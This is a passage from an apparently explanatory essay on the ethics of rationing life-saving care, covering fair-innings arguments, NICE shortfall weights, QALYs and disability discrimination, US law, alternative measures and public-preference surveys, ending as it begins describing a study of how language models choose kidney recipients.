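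The usual argument for giving a young person's death more weight is the one Murray and Acharya made for age weights: everyone passes through every age, so a rule that favours the young can treat people alike over a whole life. It has the same weakness here, because people who are already old when the rule starts would get low priority without ever having had high priority.

Fairness between lives also doesn't support ranking infants below young adults, as the complete lives system does. An infant who dies because a 20-year-old got the place in intensive care has had much less life than the 20-year-old, so fairness would put the infant first. Giving infants lower priority has to rest on the investment argument or on McMahan's account.

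Another objection is that any fixed threshold is arbitrary. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old both need the last place on a dialysis programme. If a fair innings is 70 years, neither has reached it, so they should draw lots. But the 30-year-old can argue that 40 years is a pretty good innings and that she should have the chance to reach it. A 20-year-old could then say the same about 30. The threshold keeps falling until the rule favours whoever is younger.

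Harris considers a reply that compares living a full life to running a mile. If most people need seven minutes, a runner who gets four has had no fairer a chance than one who gets three, because neither can finish. Similarly, if a full life takes 70 years, someone who has lived 40 may be no closer to a fair innings than someone who has lived 30. Harris accepts only part of this, because people also value the years they have already lived. He ends up relying on judgement, giving the younger patient priority when no reasonable person would doubt that only the other is nearing old age. This would favour a 30-year-old over a 65-year-old, but not over a 40-year-old.

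A program needs a more exact rule, and any exact age cutoff will seem unfair to someone who has just passed it. Williams's sliding weights avoid the sudden drop at a cutoff, but someone still has to choose *r*.

Tsuchiya also doubts that the threshold comes from ideas about a complete life. Proposals tend to set it at around 75 to 80, roughly the age when a typical person in a rich country dies. Where half the population died before 50, people would probably set it at 50 or lower. It might also have to rise as people live longer. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2018), in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, revisit Williams's argument for this reason and dispute the idea that longer lives place an unfair burden on the young.

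An age threshold that follows local death rates especially disadvantages poorer groups, because the earlier they die, the less life they are considered to be owed. Counting the years a person can expect to live also disadvantages them, because they usually have fewer left. A single threshold gives a rich and a poor 50-year-old an equal claim, but it also means treating a labourer who reaches 71 after decades of illness as having had as much out of life as a healthy lawyer of the same age.

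Williams's formula does better here because it counts each person's lifetime QALYs. With *r* at 0, someone who can expect 55 QALYs gets a weight of 1.11, compared with 0.92 for someone of the same age who can expect 66. A program could apply these weights only if it had data on class or past health, and using such data to choose between patients would raise further objections.

Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, suggests measuring how much people care about such gaps. Suppose half of a population lives to 78 on average and the other half to 73. Researchers ask people whether a government should give everyone two more years, or give the worse-off group four years and the better-off group none. They then reduce the four years to three, then two, to see when people change their minds. Anyone who still prefers to help only the worse-off group at two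 years would deny the better-off group two years to narrow the gap, even though the worse-off group would gain the same two years either way.

Williams points out that the same two life expectancies could describe professional and unskilled families, or women and men. Someone who would give extra weight to the poor because their life expectancy is 73 therefore has to decide whether to do the same for men. Counting healthy years makes that decision easier. In the English figures that Turner and colleagues cite, the gap between men and women nearly disappears after weighting for health. Poorer people have worse health as well as shorter lives, so weighting for health strengthens their claim.

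### How NICE measures what patients lose

NICE's severity weights put part of this debate into practice. The multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 depend on two measures, which Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, sets out:

$$\text{absolute shortfall}=Q_h-Q_c\qquad\qquad\text{proportional shortfall}=\frac{Q_h-Q_c}{Q_h}$$

*Q_h* is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives. *Q_c* is the number that patients with the condition can expect under current care. NICE discounts both at 3.5% a year. If absolute and proportional shortfall lead to different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

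| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 0.95 or more |

Wailoo works through an example condition whose patients are 62 years old on average, and a third of them are women. With the new British value set, similar people in the general population can expect 12.69 QALYs, and the patients can expect 6.03. The absolute shortfall is 6.66 and the proportional shortfall is 6.66/12.69, or 0.52. Both are well below the first cut-off, so the QALYs from a new treatment get a weight of 1.

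A second, simplified example shows the effect of age. Patients aged 20 would normally live to 80 in full health, but with their illness they will live only to 70, at a health weight of 0.5. Without discounting, they lose 35 of their remaining 60 QALYs. Discounting at 3.5% reduces the loss to about 13, which still qualifies for a weight of 1.2. Their proportional shortfall after discounting is about 0.53, meaning they lose about half of their remaining healthy life. This is almost the same as for the 62-year-olds, but a QALY for the younger group counts for 20% more.

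Absolute shortfall favours the young because they have more to lose. The 62-year-olds could not reach a shortfall of 18 even if they all died immediately. Proportional shortfall gives older people another way to qualify. Suppose a group of 85-year-olds could normally expect four discounted QALYs, but their illness leaves them with 0.1. They lose only 3.9 QALYs, but that is 97.5% of what they could have expected, so they get the full weight of 1.7. *Making use of equity sensitive QALYs* found that absolute shortfall and a measure of lifetime health identify much the same patients as worst off, while proportional shortfall hides large differences in how much people lose.

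Neither measure is a fair-innings weight, because both ignore past health. Two people of the same age and sex with the same outlook get the same weight, even if one has been ill since childhood and the other fell ill last week. The life tables also distinguish people only by age and sex, so if a disease mainly affects poorer people, who tend to die earlier anyway, the calculation overstates how much life the disease itself takes from them. Wailoo treats this as a bias, though it happens to give poorer people more weight, which Williams wanted.

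NICE's multipliers would make no difference in the invented hospital case. The four 80-year-olds, the 30-year-old and the two paralysed 50-year-olds would all die at once without help, so *Q_c* is zero and the proportional shortfall is 1 for each of them. Every QALY therefore gets the same weight of 1.7, and the 30-year-old still comes first by the same ratio. Among patients who are about to die, the young get priority under NICE's weights only to the extent that they would gain more QALYs.

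## Does counting healthy years discriminate against disabled people?

In the invented hospital case, saving the two paralysed patients would add the most years of life. A program that maximised QALYs would still let them die, because it counts each year of their lives as less than a healthy year.

Ana and Ben are invented patients of the same age. Both will die without treatment, and treatment would give each of them ten more years. Ana has a disability that the treatment would not change, and her health weight is 0.6, while Ben's is 1. Saving Ana gains 6 QALYs and saving Ben gains 10, even if Ana wants to live as much as Ben does. Saving five people like Ana therefore counts the same as saving three people like Ben.

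Some real weights are much lower. In Browne, Cryer and Stevens (2021), *Is the QALY Fit for Purpose?*, the example is Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. One economic model gave a weight of 0.21 to patients who had recently lost the ability to walk, and nobody in the model could score above 0.73. A drug that gave a patient at 0.21 ten more years in the same condition would gain only 2.1 QALYs. (A coalition that includes patients and disabled people funded the article.)

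Some health states have weights below zero. A program that maximised QALYs would withhold life-saving treatment from a patient in one of these states even if the treatment were free and nobody else needed it, so scarcity could not excuse the decision. Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist* that these weights come from the general public, while patients in such states usually consider their lives well worth living.

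People disagree about how often this affects real decisions. ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) announced a study that found no evidence that using QALYs inherently disadvantages disabled people. *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation* likewise treats the problem as more philosophical than practical. One likely reason is that agencies such as NICE usually compare two treatments for the same patients and seldom choose between a disabled patient and someone else. A program that ranked patients for intensive-care beds would routinely make that choice.

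### Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance

Harris called the problem "double jeopardy". Someone first has the misfortune of becoming disabled, and then loses the competition for life-saving treatment because of the disability.

Harris's own example does not support the charge well. He compares an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia to a patient who would have about five years of perfect health and then die, and suggests that QALYs might favour the second patient. If the accident victim would live another 30 years, that is true only when the weight for paraplegia is below one-sixth. At a weight of 0.6, the accident victim would gain 18 QALYs and the other patient 5, so the accident victim would come first. The case of Ana and Ben is a better test because only their health weights differ.

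*The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014) replies that the rule favours larger benefits and does not discount a benefit because the recipient is worse off. This is true of the formula, which ranks Ana below Ben for the same reason it ranks a healthy patient who would gain six years below one who would gain ten. But a rule can discriminate without mentioning disability. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines indirect discrimination as placing a burden on a group that is out of proportion to the benefit for others. Here the benefit is the four extra QALYs that Ben gains, which exist only if 0.6 is the right weight for Ana's life.

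The best-known reply to Harris came from the philosophers Peter Singer, John McKie and Helga Kuhse and the economist Jeff Richardson in 1995. The Pomona College course notes *QALYs and the original position* explain their argument. They first observed that people in poor health often do well under QALYs because they have more room to improve. A drug that raised Ana's weight from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years would gain 3 QALYs, while Ben, already at 1, could gain nothing.

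They conceded that disabled people can lose out when the choice is about whom to save. To decide whether that is unfair, they used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. They argued that self-interested people would want doctors to save whoever had the most to gain.

The Pomona notes add a calculation that the four did not use. Otto would live 20 more years with a new heart, and Richard 38. Someone with an even chance of being either man can expect 19 years (0.5 × 38) if Richard always gets the heart, but 14.5 if a coin toss decides. For Ana and Ben, the same method gives 5 QALYs if Ben always comes first and 4 if a coin toss decides.

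Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, made four replies:

- Everyone has the same interest in staying alive.
- People behind the veil could not prefer saving one patient over another, because they wouldn't know which one they were.
- They might also choose something unjust, such as slavery, so their choice would prove little.
- Rawls himself thought they would choose whichever rule had the best worst outcome.

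The calculation answers the second reply, since people can compare the average results of two rules without knowing who they are. The fourth reply does not help Ana, because the worst outcome is death under either rule, but it supports another of Harris's views, that saving lives should come before improving them. The worst outcome of funding dialysis first is living with an arthritic hip, while the worst outcome of funding hip replacements first is dying of kidney failure.

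Singer and his co-authors defended their position again in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*. One gap in their argument is that it takes the health weights as given. If Ana's life is as good for her as Ben's is for him, her weight should be 1, and both rules then score 5.

The veil argument also leaves out how the risks are distributed. It gives people a reason to accept the rule before they know whether they will be disabled, but Ana already knows that she is, and she may have been disabled since birth. With a coin toss she has an even chance every time she competes with someone like Ben, but if doctors maximise QALYs she has none. Age weights can be defended on the ground that everyone passes through every age. That defence does not apply to disability, because many disabled people will never have a turn at being favoured.

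### Whose ratings should count?

People with disabilities tend to rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect, which researchers call the disability paradox. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, reviews two articles about it. According to *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, both health professionals and the general public rate conditions lower than the people who live with them do, so the choice of raters affects the weights.

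Some of the gap may come from mistakes by people without the disability. Someone asked to imagine being blind may think about the shock of losing their sight rather than ordinary life ten years later. Prejudice may also lower the ratings.

Adaptation explains another part. Newly disabled people learn skills, rearrange their homes and take up activities that suit them, which makes their lives better, so a higher rating afterwards is accurate. But people may also lower their expectations, or use the scale differently, so that 9 out of 10 comes to mean "9, considering my condition". In either case, a higher rating can hide a loss. The philosopher Dan Brock argued that knowing what a disability is like does not make someone the best judge of how much it takes away. Murray worried that people who had adjusted to a disability might understate what they needed.

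Adaptation can't explain why someone blind from birth rates their life highly, because they have no loss to get used to. Even when people do adapt, that doesn't show that outsiders' lower ratings were right.

A high life-satisfaction rating doesn't imply a health weight of 1. A wheelchair user might be as satisfied with life as the neighbours and still be willing to give up some years to be able to walk, which would give a weight below 1 in a time trade-off. The disability paradox is therefore a reason to suspect that many weights are too low, but not a reason to set them all to 1.

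*Disability and Health Care Rationing* also points out that ratings of a disability's burden partly reflect stigma, unemployment and inaccessible buildings. Wheelchair users in a town without ramps would probably have worse lives, so their years of life would be given lower weights. A program using those weights would then give them lower priority for life-saving care because the town had failed to build ramps. Better medical data would not solve this, since the low ratings could be accurate.

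Averages also hide how much the public disagrees. Browne and colleagues cite a Canadian survey in which people rated a health state with extreme anxiety or depression and some difficulty with self-care and usual activities. The median rating was 0.5, but half of the answers were below 0.338 or above 0.725. Ten years in that state would be worth about 3.4 QALYs at the lower figure and 7.3 at the higher.

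The main argument for using public ratings is that the public pays for the health service. This is a good reason to consult taxpayers about how to divide a budget, but a poor one for letting them judge whether Ana's life is worth as much to her as Ben's is to him. Ana's own view seems a better guide to that. People who have lived both with and without a condition probably know most about the value of curing it. A standard QALY uses the same weight to value a person's life and to value a cure.

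### The price of a high weight

Using the same health weight, *w*, to value both longer life and a cure creates a dilemma. Ten more years for a disabled person are worth 10*w* QALYs, and curing the disability for ten years is worth 10(1 − *w*). These values add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other.

| Health weight | Ten more years with the disability | Ten years of being cured |
|---|---|---|
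| 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the cure costs £60,000. At a weight of 0.6, that is £15,000 per QALY, well below NICE's usual threshold. At 0.95, it is £120,000, and NICE would probably reject the cure. Raising the weight protects disabled people who need life-saving care, but it makes treating or preventing their condition look like poor value. Some disabled people don't want a cure, but others do.

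Brock suggested escaping the dilemma by ignoring disability's effects on both the quality and the length of life when deciding whom to save. He thought that counting them would conflict with the equal moral worth of persons. *Disability, discrimination and death*, which is about newborn babies, replies, much as Chappell did to Harris, that a treatment can be worth less to a baby without the baby being worth less. This is a fair point about choosing between treatments for one child, but it doesn't show that doctors may use the same comparison to choose between two children.

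*Bubbles under the wallpaper*, by Beckstead and Ord, shows that it is difficult to keep the two kinds of choice separate. Alice and Beth are 20 and have a disease that will soon kill them. A clinic can provide only one of three treatments. The QALYs below use a weight of 0.5 for blindness, which Beckstead and Ord describe as a common value.

| Treatment | Result | Life-years | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
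| X | Alice lives 45 years, blind | 45 | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth lives 60 years, blind | 60 | 30 |
| Z | Beth lives 35 years in full health | 35 | 35 |

Beth has thought hard about it and strongly prefers Z to Y. Beckstead and Ord compare the treatments in pairs:

- Between X and Y, the clinic should choose Y, because Beth would gain 15 more years than Alice in the same condition.
- Between Y and Z, it should choose Z, because Beth prefers it and Alice is unaffected.
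- Between X and Z, choosing Z would mean passing over Alice, who would live ten years longer, only because she would be blind. Avoiding that discrimination means choosing X.

The choices form a circle, so any rule has to favour a smaller benefit, override Beth's wishes without benefiting anyone, discriminate against Alice, or accept circular preferences.

Circular preferences lead to strange behaviour. Suppose a doctor gives the right to treatment to whoever could gain the most years, and then lets that person pick. With all three treatments available, Beth wins because she could gain the most years from Y, but she picks Z. Just before the doctor injects her, the vial of Y breaks. Nobody was going to use it, but now Alice could gain the most years, so the doctor has to treat Alice instead. Drawing lots doesn't avoid the problem, because the same circle reappears in the chances that each treatment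 should get.

Beckstead and Ord conclude that discriminating may be the least bad option, or at least that the case for replacing QALYs is weaker than it looked. *Bursting Bubbles?*, a reply to them, points out that defending QALYs this way is different from denying that they discriminate. Beckstead and Ord's argument shows that avoiding discrimination has drawbacks, but it doesn't justify any particular weight. With the Global Burden of Disease study's 2010 disability weight for blindness, 0.20, the scores would be 36 for X, 48 for Y and 35 for Z. A program using these scores would rank Alice above a sighted Beth, but it would also blind Beth against her wishes.

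### What American law allows

The United States has restricted QALYs more than most countries. The dispute began in Oregon, which wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to more people. To fund this, the state planned to rank treatments and pay only for those high enough on the list. An early ranking put capping teeth above removing an inflamed appendix, because the state could cap hundreds of teeth for the price of one operation.

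The ranking also drew on a survey of how residents rated life with various health problems. In August 1992 the federal health department refused to approve the plan, saying it could violate the 1990 Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon revised the ranking and won approval in 1993.

Congress then restricted the use of QALYs directly. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created an institute to compare treatments and barred it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what care to recommend. The Act also prevents Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The Act does not stop researchers from calculating QALYs.

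In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, concluded that QALYs discriminate against disabled people and urged the government not to rely on them. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, but not to set them using standard QALYs or other methods that discriminate against people who are old, disabled or terminally ill (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024, *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*). In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a broader bill to keep QALYs out of coverage and payment decisions in federal health programmes (Doctor and Lakdawalla, 2024, *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*), but it did not become law that session.

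In May 2024 the health department issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. The rule applies to hospitals, state Medicaid programmes and others that receive the department's money. They may not use a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability if doing so denies disabled people care or gives them less access to it. Using 0.6 to rank Ana below Ben for a bed would obviously break the rule. Using health weights to measure how much a treatment improves someone's health is still allowed.

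A lawsuit has since removed part of that rule. Seventeen states sued in September 2024, but only Alaska, Florida and Texas remained by late July 2026, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026). The State of Texas' *Plaintiff States’ Opposed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) asked the court to strike down the whole rule, but its arguments were mainly about the requirement to serve disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. The Justice Department declined to defend the rule, according to NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026).

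Hess (2026) reports in *Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions in 2024 Section 504 Rule* that the judge vacated the community-integration requirements on 23 September 2026. The clause on value assessment therefore appears to remain in force. The limits in the two Acts of Congress also appear to remain in force. Medicare is still setting prices under the Inflation Reduction Act, and Gardner (2026) reports the latest round in *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*.

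### Attempts to repair the QALY

These American limits are aimed mostly at discounting extra years of life, not at measuring better health. The equal value of life-years gained (evLYG) separates the two in the same way. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, reports it alongside QALYs. Every added year gets the same weight, 0.851, which is the average health of the American population. Better health still counts in the years a patient would have lived anyway:

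$$\text{evLYG}=0.851\times\text{years added}+\text{rise in health weight}\times\text{years lived anyway}$$

Saving Ana and saving Ben now both score 8.51.

Health years in total (HYT) also separates length from quality, but adds them together:

$$\text{HYT}=\text{years lived}+\text{health weight}\times T$$

*T* is the longest survival among the options being compared, and every option uses the same *T*. For Ana, treatment scores 10 + (0.6 × 10) = 16. No treatment scores 0 + (0.6 × 10) = 6, because the formula applies her health weight to the full ten years even if she dies at once. Treatment therefore raises her score by 10. Ben's scores are 20 with treatment and 10 without, so his score also rises by 10.

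The measures differ when a treatment both improves health and lengthens life. For example, a patient might live five years at a weight of 0.4 without a drug and ten years at 0.6 with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 10 − 5 | 5 |
| QALYs | (10 × 0.6) − (5 × 0.4) | 4 |
| evLYG | (0.851 × 5) + (0.2 × 5) | 5.26 |
| HYT | [10 + (0.6 × 10)] − [5 + (0.4 × 10)] | 7 |

The evLYG gives no credit for better health during the added years and no penalty for side effects in them, so its ranking of two treatments can change depending on whether they are compared with each other or with no treatment. Suppose a patient who would otherwise die at once could have ten years at a weight of 0.4 or nine years at 0.9. Compared with no treatment, the first option scores 8.51 and the second 7.66. But if the two options are compared directly, the first adds one year, worth 0.851, and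 lowers the health weight by 0.5 for nine years, which subtracts 4.5, so the second ranks well ahead. Most patients would presumably want the second option, but a program that compared every treatment with no treatment would choose the first.

HYT has a different flaw, which resembles the broken vial. Adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two, as the next table shows.

| Treatment | Years | Health weight | QALYs | HYT, A and B only | HYT, all three |
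|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 17 | 20.5 |
| B | 8 | 0.85 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 20.75 |
| C | 15 | 0.2 | 3 | n/a | 18 |

With only A and B on the list, *T* is ten years and A comes first. Adding C, which ranks last, raises *T* to 15 years. This gives health more influence, and B overtakes A. Mike Paulden and colleagues criticised HYT for this. The response, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, argues that breaking the standard rules of rational choice may more accurately reflect what patients want. That may be true of some patients, but it is an awkward defence for a program's objective, because a developer could change which treatment the program recommends by adding a bad one to its list.

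Doctor and Lakdawalla prefer to keep the health weights and drop the assumption that a QALY is worth the same to everyone. Under their model, Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE), a given health improvement counts for more when the person is in worse health. In a simplified version, Ana's 6 QALYs would match Ben's 10 if each of hers counted for 1.67. They say that with realistic preferences the model eliminates disability discrimination entirely. That depends on how strong those preferences are, since Ana's total would still be lower than Ben's if each of her QALYs counted for less than 1.67, and would be higher if each counted for more. Lakdawalla has received income from several drug companies, which could charge more if payers valued treatments for very sick people more highly.

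### Ventilators and shorter lives

Removing health weights would also give Ana and Ben ten years each. But many disabilities shorten life. If Ana could expect only six years after treatment, she would again score 6 to Ben's 10. The evLYG would score them 5.1 and 8.5, and HYT 6 and 10, so neither repair would make their scores equal.

Other measurements can have the same effect. If a disability lowered the chance that treatment would work from 100% to 60%, Ana's ten years would again count as six. If treating her cost more, because of complications or special equipment, she would rank lower on years gained per pound even with the same outcome. But ignoring every such difference would sometimes waste treatment on people it could not help, which would not benefit disabled people either.

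In the spring of 2020, American states feared running out of ventilators and had to decide which differences between patients should count in rationing them. Jirik (2020) noted in *Disability and Rationing of Care amid COVID-19* that the states' guidelines varied. An older Alabama plan said that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee's guidelines excluded some people with spinal muscular atrophy, a condition that weakens the muscles.

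Disability groups complained to the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights. On 28 March 2020 the office warned that hospitals could not deny care because of stereotypes, assessments of quality of life, or judgements about a person's worth. Alabama dropped its old criteria within two weeks, and Pennsylvania revised its guidelines later in April. Tennessee and Utah followed that summer. Their revisions also told hospitals to stop considering patients' long-term life expectancy and look only at short-term survival.

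Tennessee and Utah shortened the horizon in the general formula. If only survival to hospital discharge counts, Ana's six years and Ben's ten are worth the same. The four months that a patient with advanced cancer might have left are also worth the same, which many people would find hard to accept.

A short horizon also depends on accurate predictions. Hospitals often estimate short-term survival with scores that include how well a patient speaks and moves. Someone who could not speak before falling ill may appear less likely to survive than they are, unless staff adjust the score.

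A one-year horizon would be a compromise. Ana and Ben would each score a full year, and the cancer patient would score a third of a year. But a disabled patient who could expect to live only eight months would still rank below Ben.

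## What do people choose, and what do AI models choose?

The states that revised their ventilator rules in 2020 were responding to complaints from disability groups, not to evidence about what most people wanted. Researchers have collected such evidence for decades by asking people whom they would save, and they now ask similar questions of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most people favour the young, but how strongly depends heavily on the question.

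### How many 75-year-olds equal one 55-year-old?

*Public preferences for saving lives versus life-years* (Parra-Mujica, Roope and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in 12 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the researchers' own summary, Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?*, more than 14,000 people took part, in countries including Britain, the United States, China, Brazil and Uganda. They chose whether to give a life-saving vaccine to a 55-year-old with about 30 years left to live or to one or more 75-year-olds with about ten years left each. The researchers varied the number of 75-year-olds to estimate how many people would consider equal to one 55-year-old.

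The exchange rate is 1 for someone who counts every life the same and 3 for someone who maximises years of life. About two-thirds of participants chose the 55-year-old over one 75-year-old, and the average rate was about 2.5. The rate was below 3 in most of the 12 countries.

Gavi presents this as a gap between public opinion and the QALY, but the gap depends on the benchmark. Thirty years are worth three times as much as ten only if future years are not discounted. At NICE's discount rate of 3.5%, they are worth only about 2.2 times as much, so the public's 2.5 would be slightly too high instead of too low. Discounting at 2% gives almost exactly 2.5. Lower health weights in old age would raise the benchmark again. The result is therefore good evidence against counting lives alone, but weaker evidence against counting years.

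Other rules also give a ratio of 2.5. For example, each rescue could be worth the years it adds plus a fixed bonus for saving a life. With a bonus of 3.3 years, saving the 55-year-old is worth 33.3 years and saving each 75-year-old is worth 13.3. These rules give different ratios at other ages, but we can't tell from a single exchange rate which one people have in mind.

In some versions of the experiment, participants also learned whether the people they could save were working. When both had the same employment status, the rate fell to just over 2. When only the 55-year-old had a job, it rose above 3. When only the 75-year-old had one, many participants preferred to save the 75-year-old. Employment may also affect answers to surveys that don't mention it, since people could assume that a 55-year-old works and a 75-year-old has retired.

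The difference changes the result in the invented hospital case if the choice is between the 30-year-old, with 50 years left, and the four 80-year-olds, with six each. With a bonus of 3.3 years per rescue, the 30-year-old wins by 53 years to 37. An exchange rate of exactly 2 implies a bonus of ten years, and the four 80-year-olds then win by 64 to 60. At a rate of 2.1 the 30-year-old is narrowly ahead again, and no survey can measure public opinion precisely enough to settle a case that close.

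An average can also describe a view that hardly anyone holds. If a third of people had a rate of 1 and the rest had a rate of 3.25, the average would be 2.5. In *Polarized citizen preferences for the ethical allocation of scarce medical resources*, Bonnefon reports a split of this kind in 20 countries. Some people wanted hospitals to use a lottery or first come, first served, without ranking patients. Others wanted hospitals to use all the common criteria together. The least controversial criterion was prognosis, meaning how well a patient is likely to do.

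### Age or years left?

The 55-year-old in the vaccine experiment is younger than the 75-year-old and also has more years to gain. Participants who chose to save the 55-year-old may have wanted to save more years of life, or they may have thought that the 75-year-old had already had a fair share of life.

A survey described by the blog Healthcare Economist (2025) isolated the effect of age by keeping the years gained equal. Participants compared patients aged 20, 40, 60 and 80. In most comparisons, between 41% and 47% chose the younger patient, and about a third were indifferent. The exception was a 60-year-old against an 80-year-old, where 56% chose the younger. This is consistent with a fair innings of around 70 years, which falls between those two ages. Overall, priority for the young is much less popular when they would gain no more years than older patients.

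An older American study, *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), found a far stronger preference. The researchers asked people by telephone to choose between two medical programmes with the same cost. One would save 200 people from diseases that kill 20-year-olds. The other would save people from diseases that kill 60-year-olds, and the researchers varied how many it would save from 100 to 6,000. Other participants compared 60-year-olds with people aged 30 or 40. The table gives the median (middle) participant's answer.

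| Younger person | 60-year-olds with the same total years left | 60-year-olds that people treated as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | About 3 | 7 or 8 |
| Aged 30 | Between 2 and 3 | 11 |
| Aged 40 | About 2 | 7 |

Saving 600 people aged 60 would add roughly the same number of years as saving 200 people aged 20, yet 86% chose to save the 200. About 40% chose them even over 6,000 people aged 60, while 5% preferred to save 100 people aged 60. Answers therefore varied very widely around the median of seven or eight.

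Participants also placed the most value on saving people in early adulthood, instead of valuing people steadily less with age. Cropper and colleagues estimated that the value peaked at age 28, close to the peak of 25 in the WHO's former age weights. They suggest this is because people of about 30 are often raising children, much as Murray did. Older participants favoured the young as much as younger participants did, so self-interest does not explain the result.

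Counting years left gives a rate of about 3 both for a 20-year-old against 60-year-olds and for a 55-year-old against 75-year-olds. The American survey found a rate more than twice as high for the first pair, while the vaccine experiment found a slightly lower one for the second. The studies also covered different countries, about 30 years apart. In the vaccine experiment, participants were told how many years each person had left, while those in the American survey had to guess. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty, but reasonably doubt that anyone believes a 20-year-old has seven times as many years left as a 60-year-old.

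### How the wording changes the answer

Even a small change in wording can change what people count. *How Do People Value Life?* asked participants to rate policies for distributing vaccines in a flu epidemic. When the researchers described the policies in terms of lives saved, people judged them by the years of life gained. When the descriptions referred to lives lost, people considered how many years the beneficiaries had already lived, and gave priority to the young on that basis. The first wording produces something like a QALY objective, and the second produces something like a fair innings. (Unlike the American telephone survey, this study found that younger participants favoured the young more strongly than older participants did.)

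People's choices also depend on whether the question is about saving or killing. According to *Valuing different human lives*, people see lives as more equal, though not completely equal, when they think about the right not to be killed than when they think about the right to be rescued. Age has a large effect on whom they choose to rescue.

Discussion can change the answer as well. *Queue questions*, an article on the ethics of vaccine priority, cites a British study that found members of the public overwhelmingly gave intensive care to the patients with longer life expectancy. But in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, people who discussed the principles in groups strongly favoured saving the most lives over saving the most years. Most agreed that "a life is a life". They wanted doctors to consider a patient's chance of surviving the illness, and accepted frailty as a guide to that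 chance.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Survey dilemmas typically present each patient's life expectancy as a fact, but people in the discussion groups immediately questioned whether doctors could predict it, even for one patient of 40 and another of 60. Some of their support for counting lives may therefore come from distrust of the forecasts. A program with more accurate forecasts could reduce that distrust, but it would not change the belief that every life has equal value.

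### Forty million choices about a car

In the largest study of such choices, *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The accidents differed in nine ways, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

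The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones, so the young survived about three times out of four. Visitors spared a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman most often. Their preference for saving babies differs from the complete lives system, which gives infants low priority, and from age weights that start at zero.

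The preference for the young varied by culture. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by how their participants answered. The "western" group includes North America and many European countries, and the "eastern" group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. MIT News reports that the tendency to spare the young was stronger in a third, "southern" group, especially compared with the eastern one. Participants' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference, and none reversed any of the nine preferences.

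These results show that visitors preferred to save one child over one pensioner, but not how many pensioners would outweigh the child. A more serious problem is that visitors had to choose one side in every accident, so nobody could answer that age should not matter.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups. One group had to say which people a car should kill, and its answers closely matched those on the website. The other group could also choose to have the car treat both sides equally, and overwhelmingly did so. For example, 87.7% of those forced to choose between men and women saved the women, but 97.9% of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

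In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option, which people might have liked only because it did not mention killing. The new version said that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and most people still chose it. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered features such as age and sex.

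A car that ignores age but counts people is minimising deaths, which is the simplest objective. The apparently strong public support for this objective may not carry over to medicine. A car that swerves kills someone who was not otherwise in danger, and people see lives as more equal when the question is about killing. A hospital with one bed and two dying patients is choosing whom to rescue. In that setting, about two-thirds of people in the survey with equal gains expressed a preference based on age, even though they could have said they were indifferent.

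### Which patient should get the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same dilemmas that earlier researchers had given to people, in which two patients need the one available kidney. The models included GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, three versions of Google's Gemini, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers released all nine in 2024 or 2025 and have since replaced most of them, so the findings may not describe current models.

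The study had three sets of dilemmas:

| Dilemmas | Features of the patients |
|---|---|
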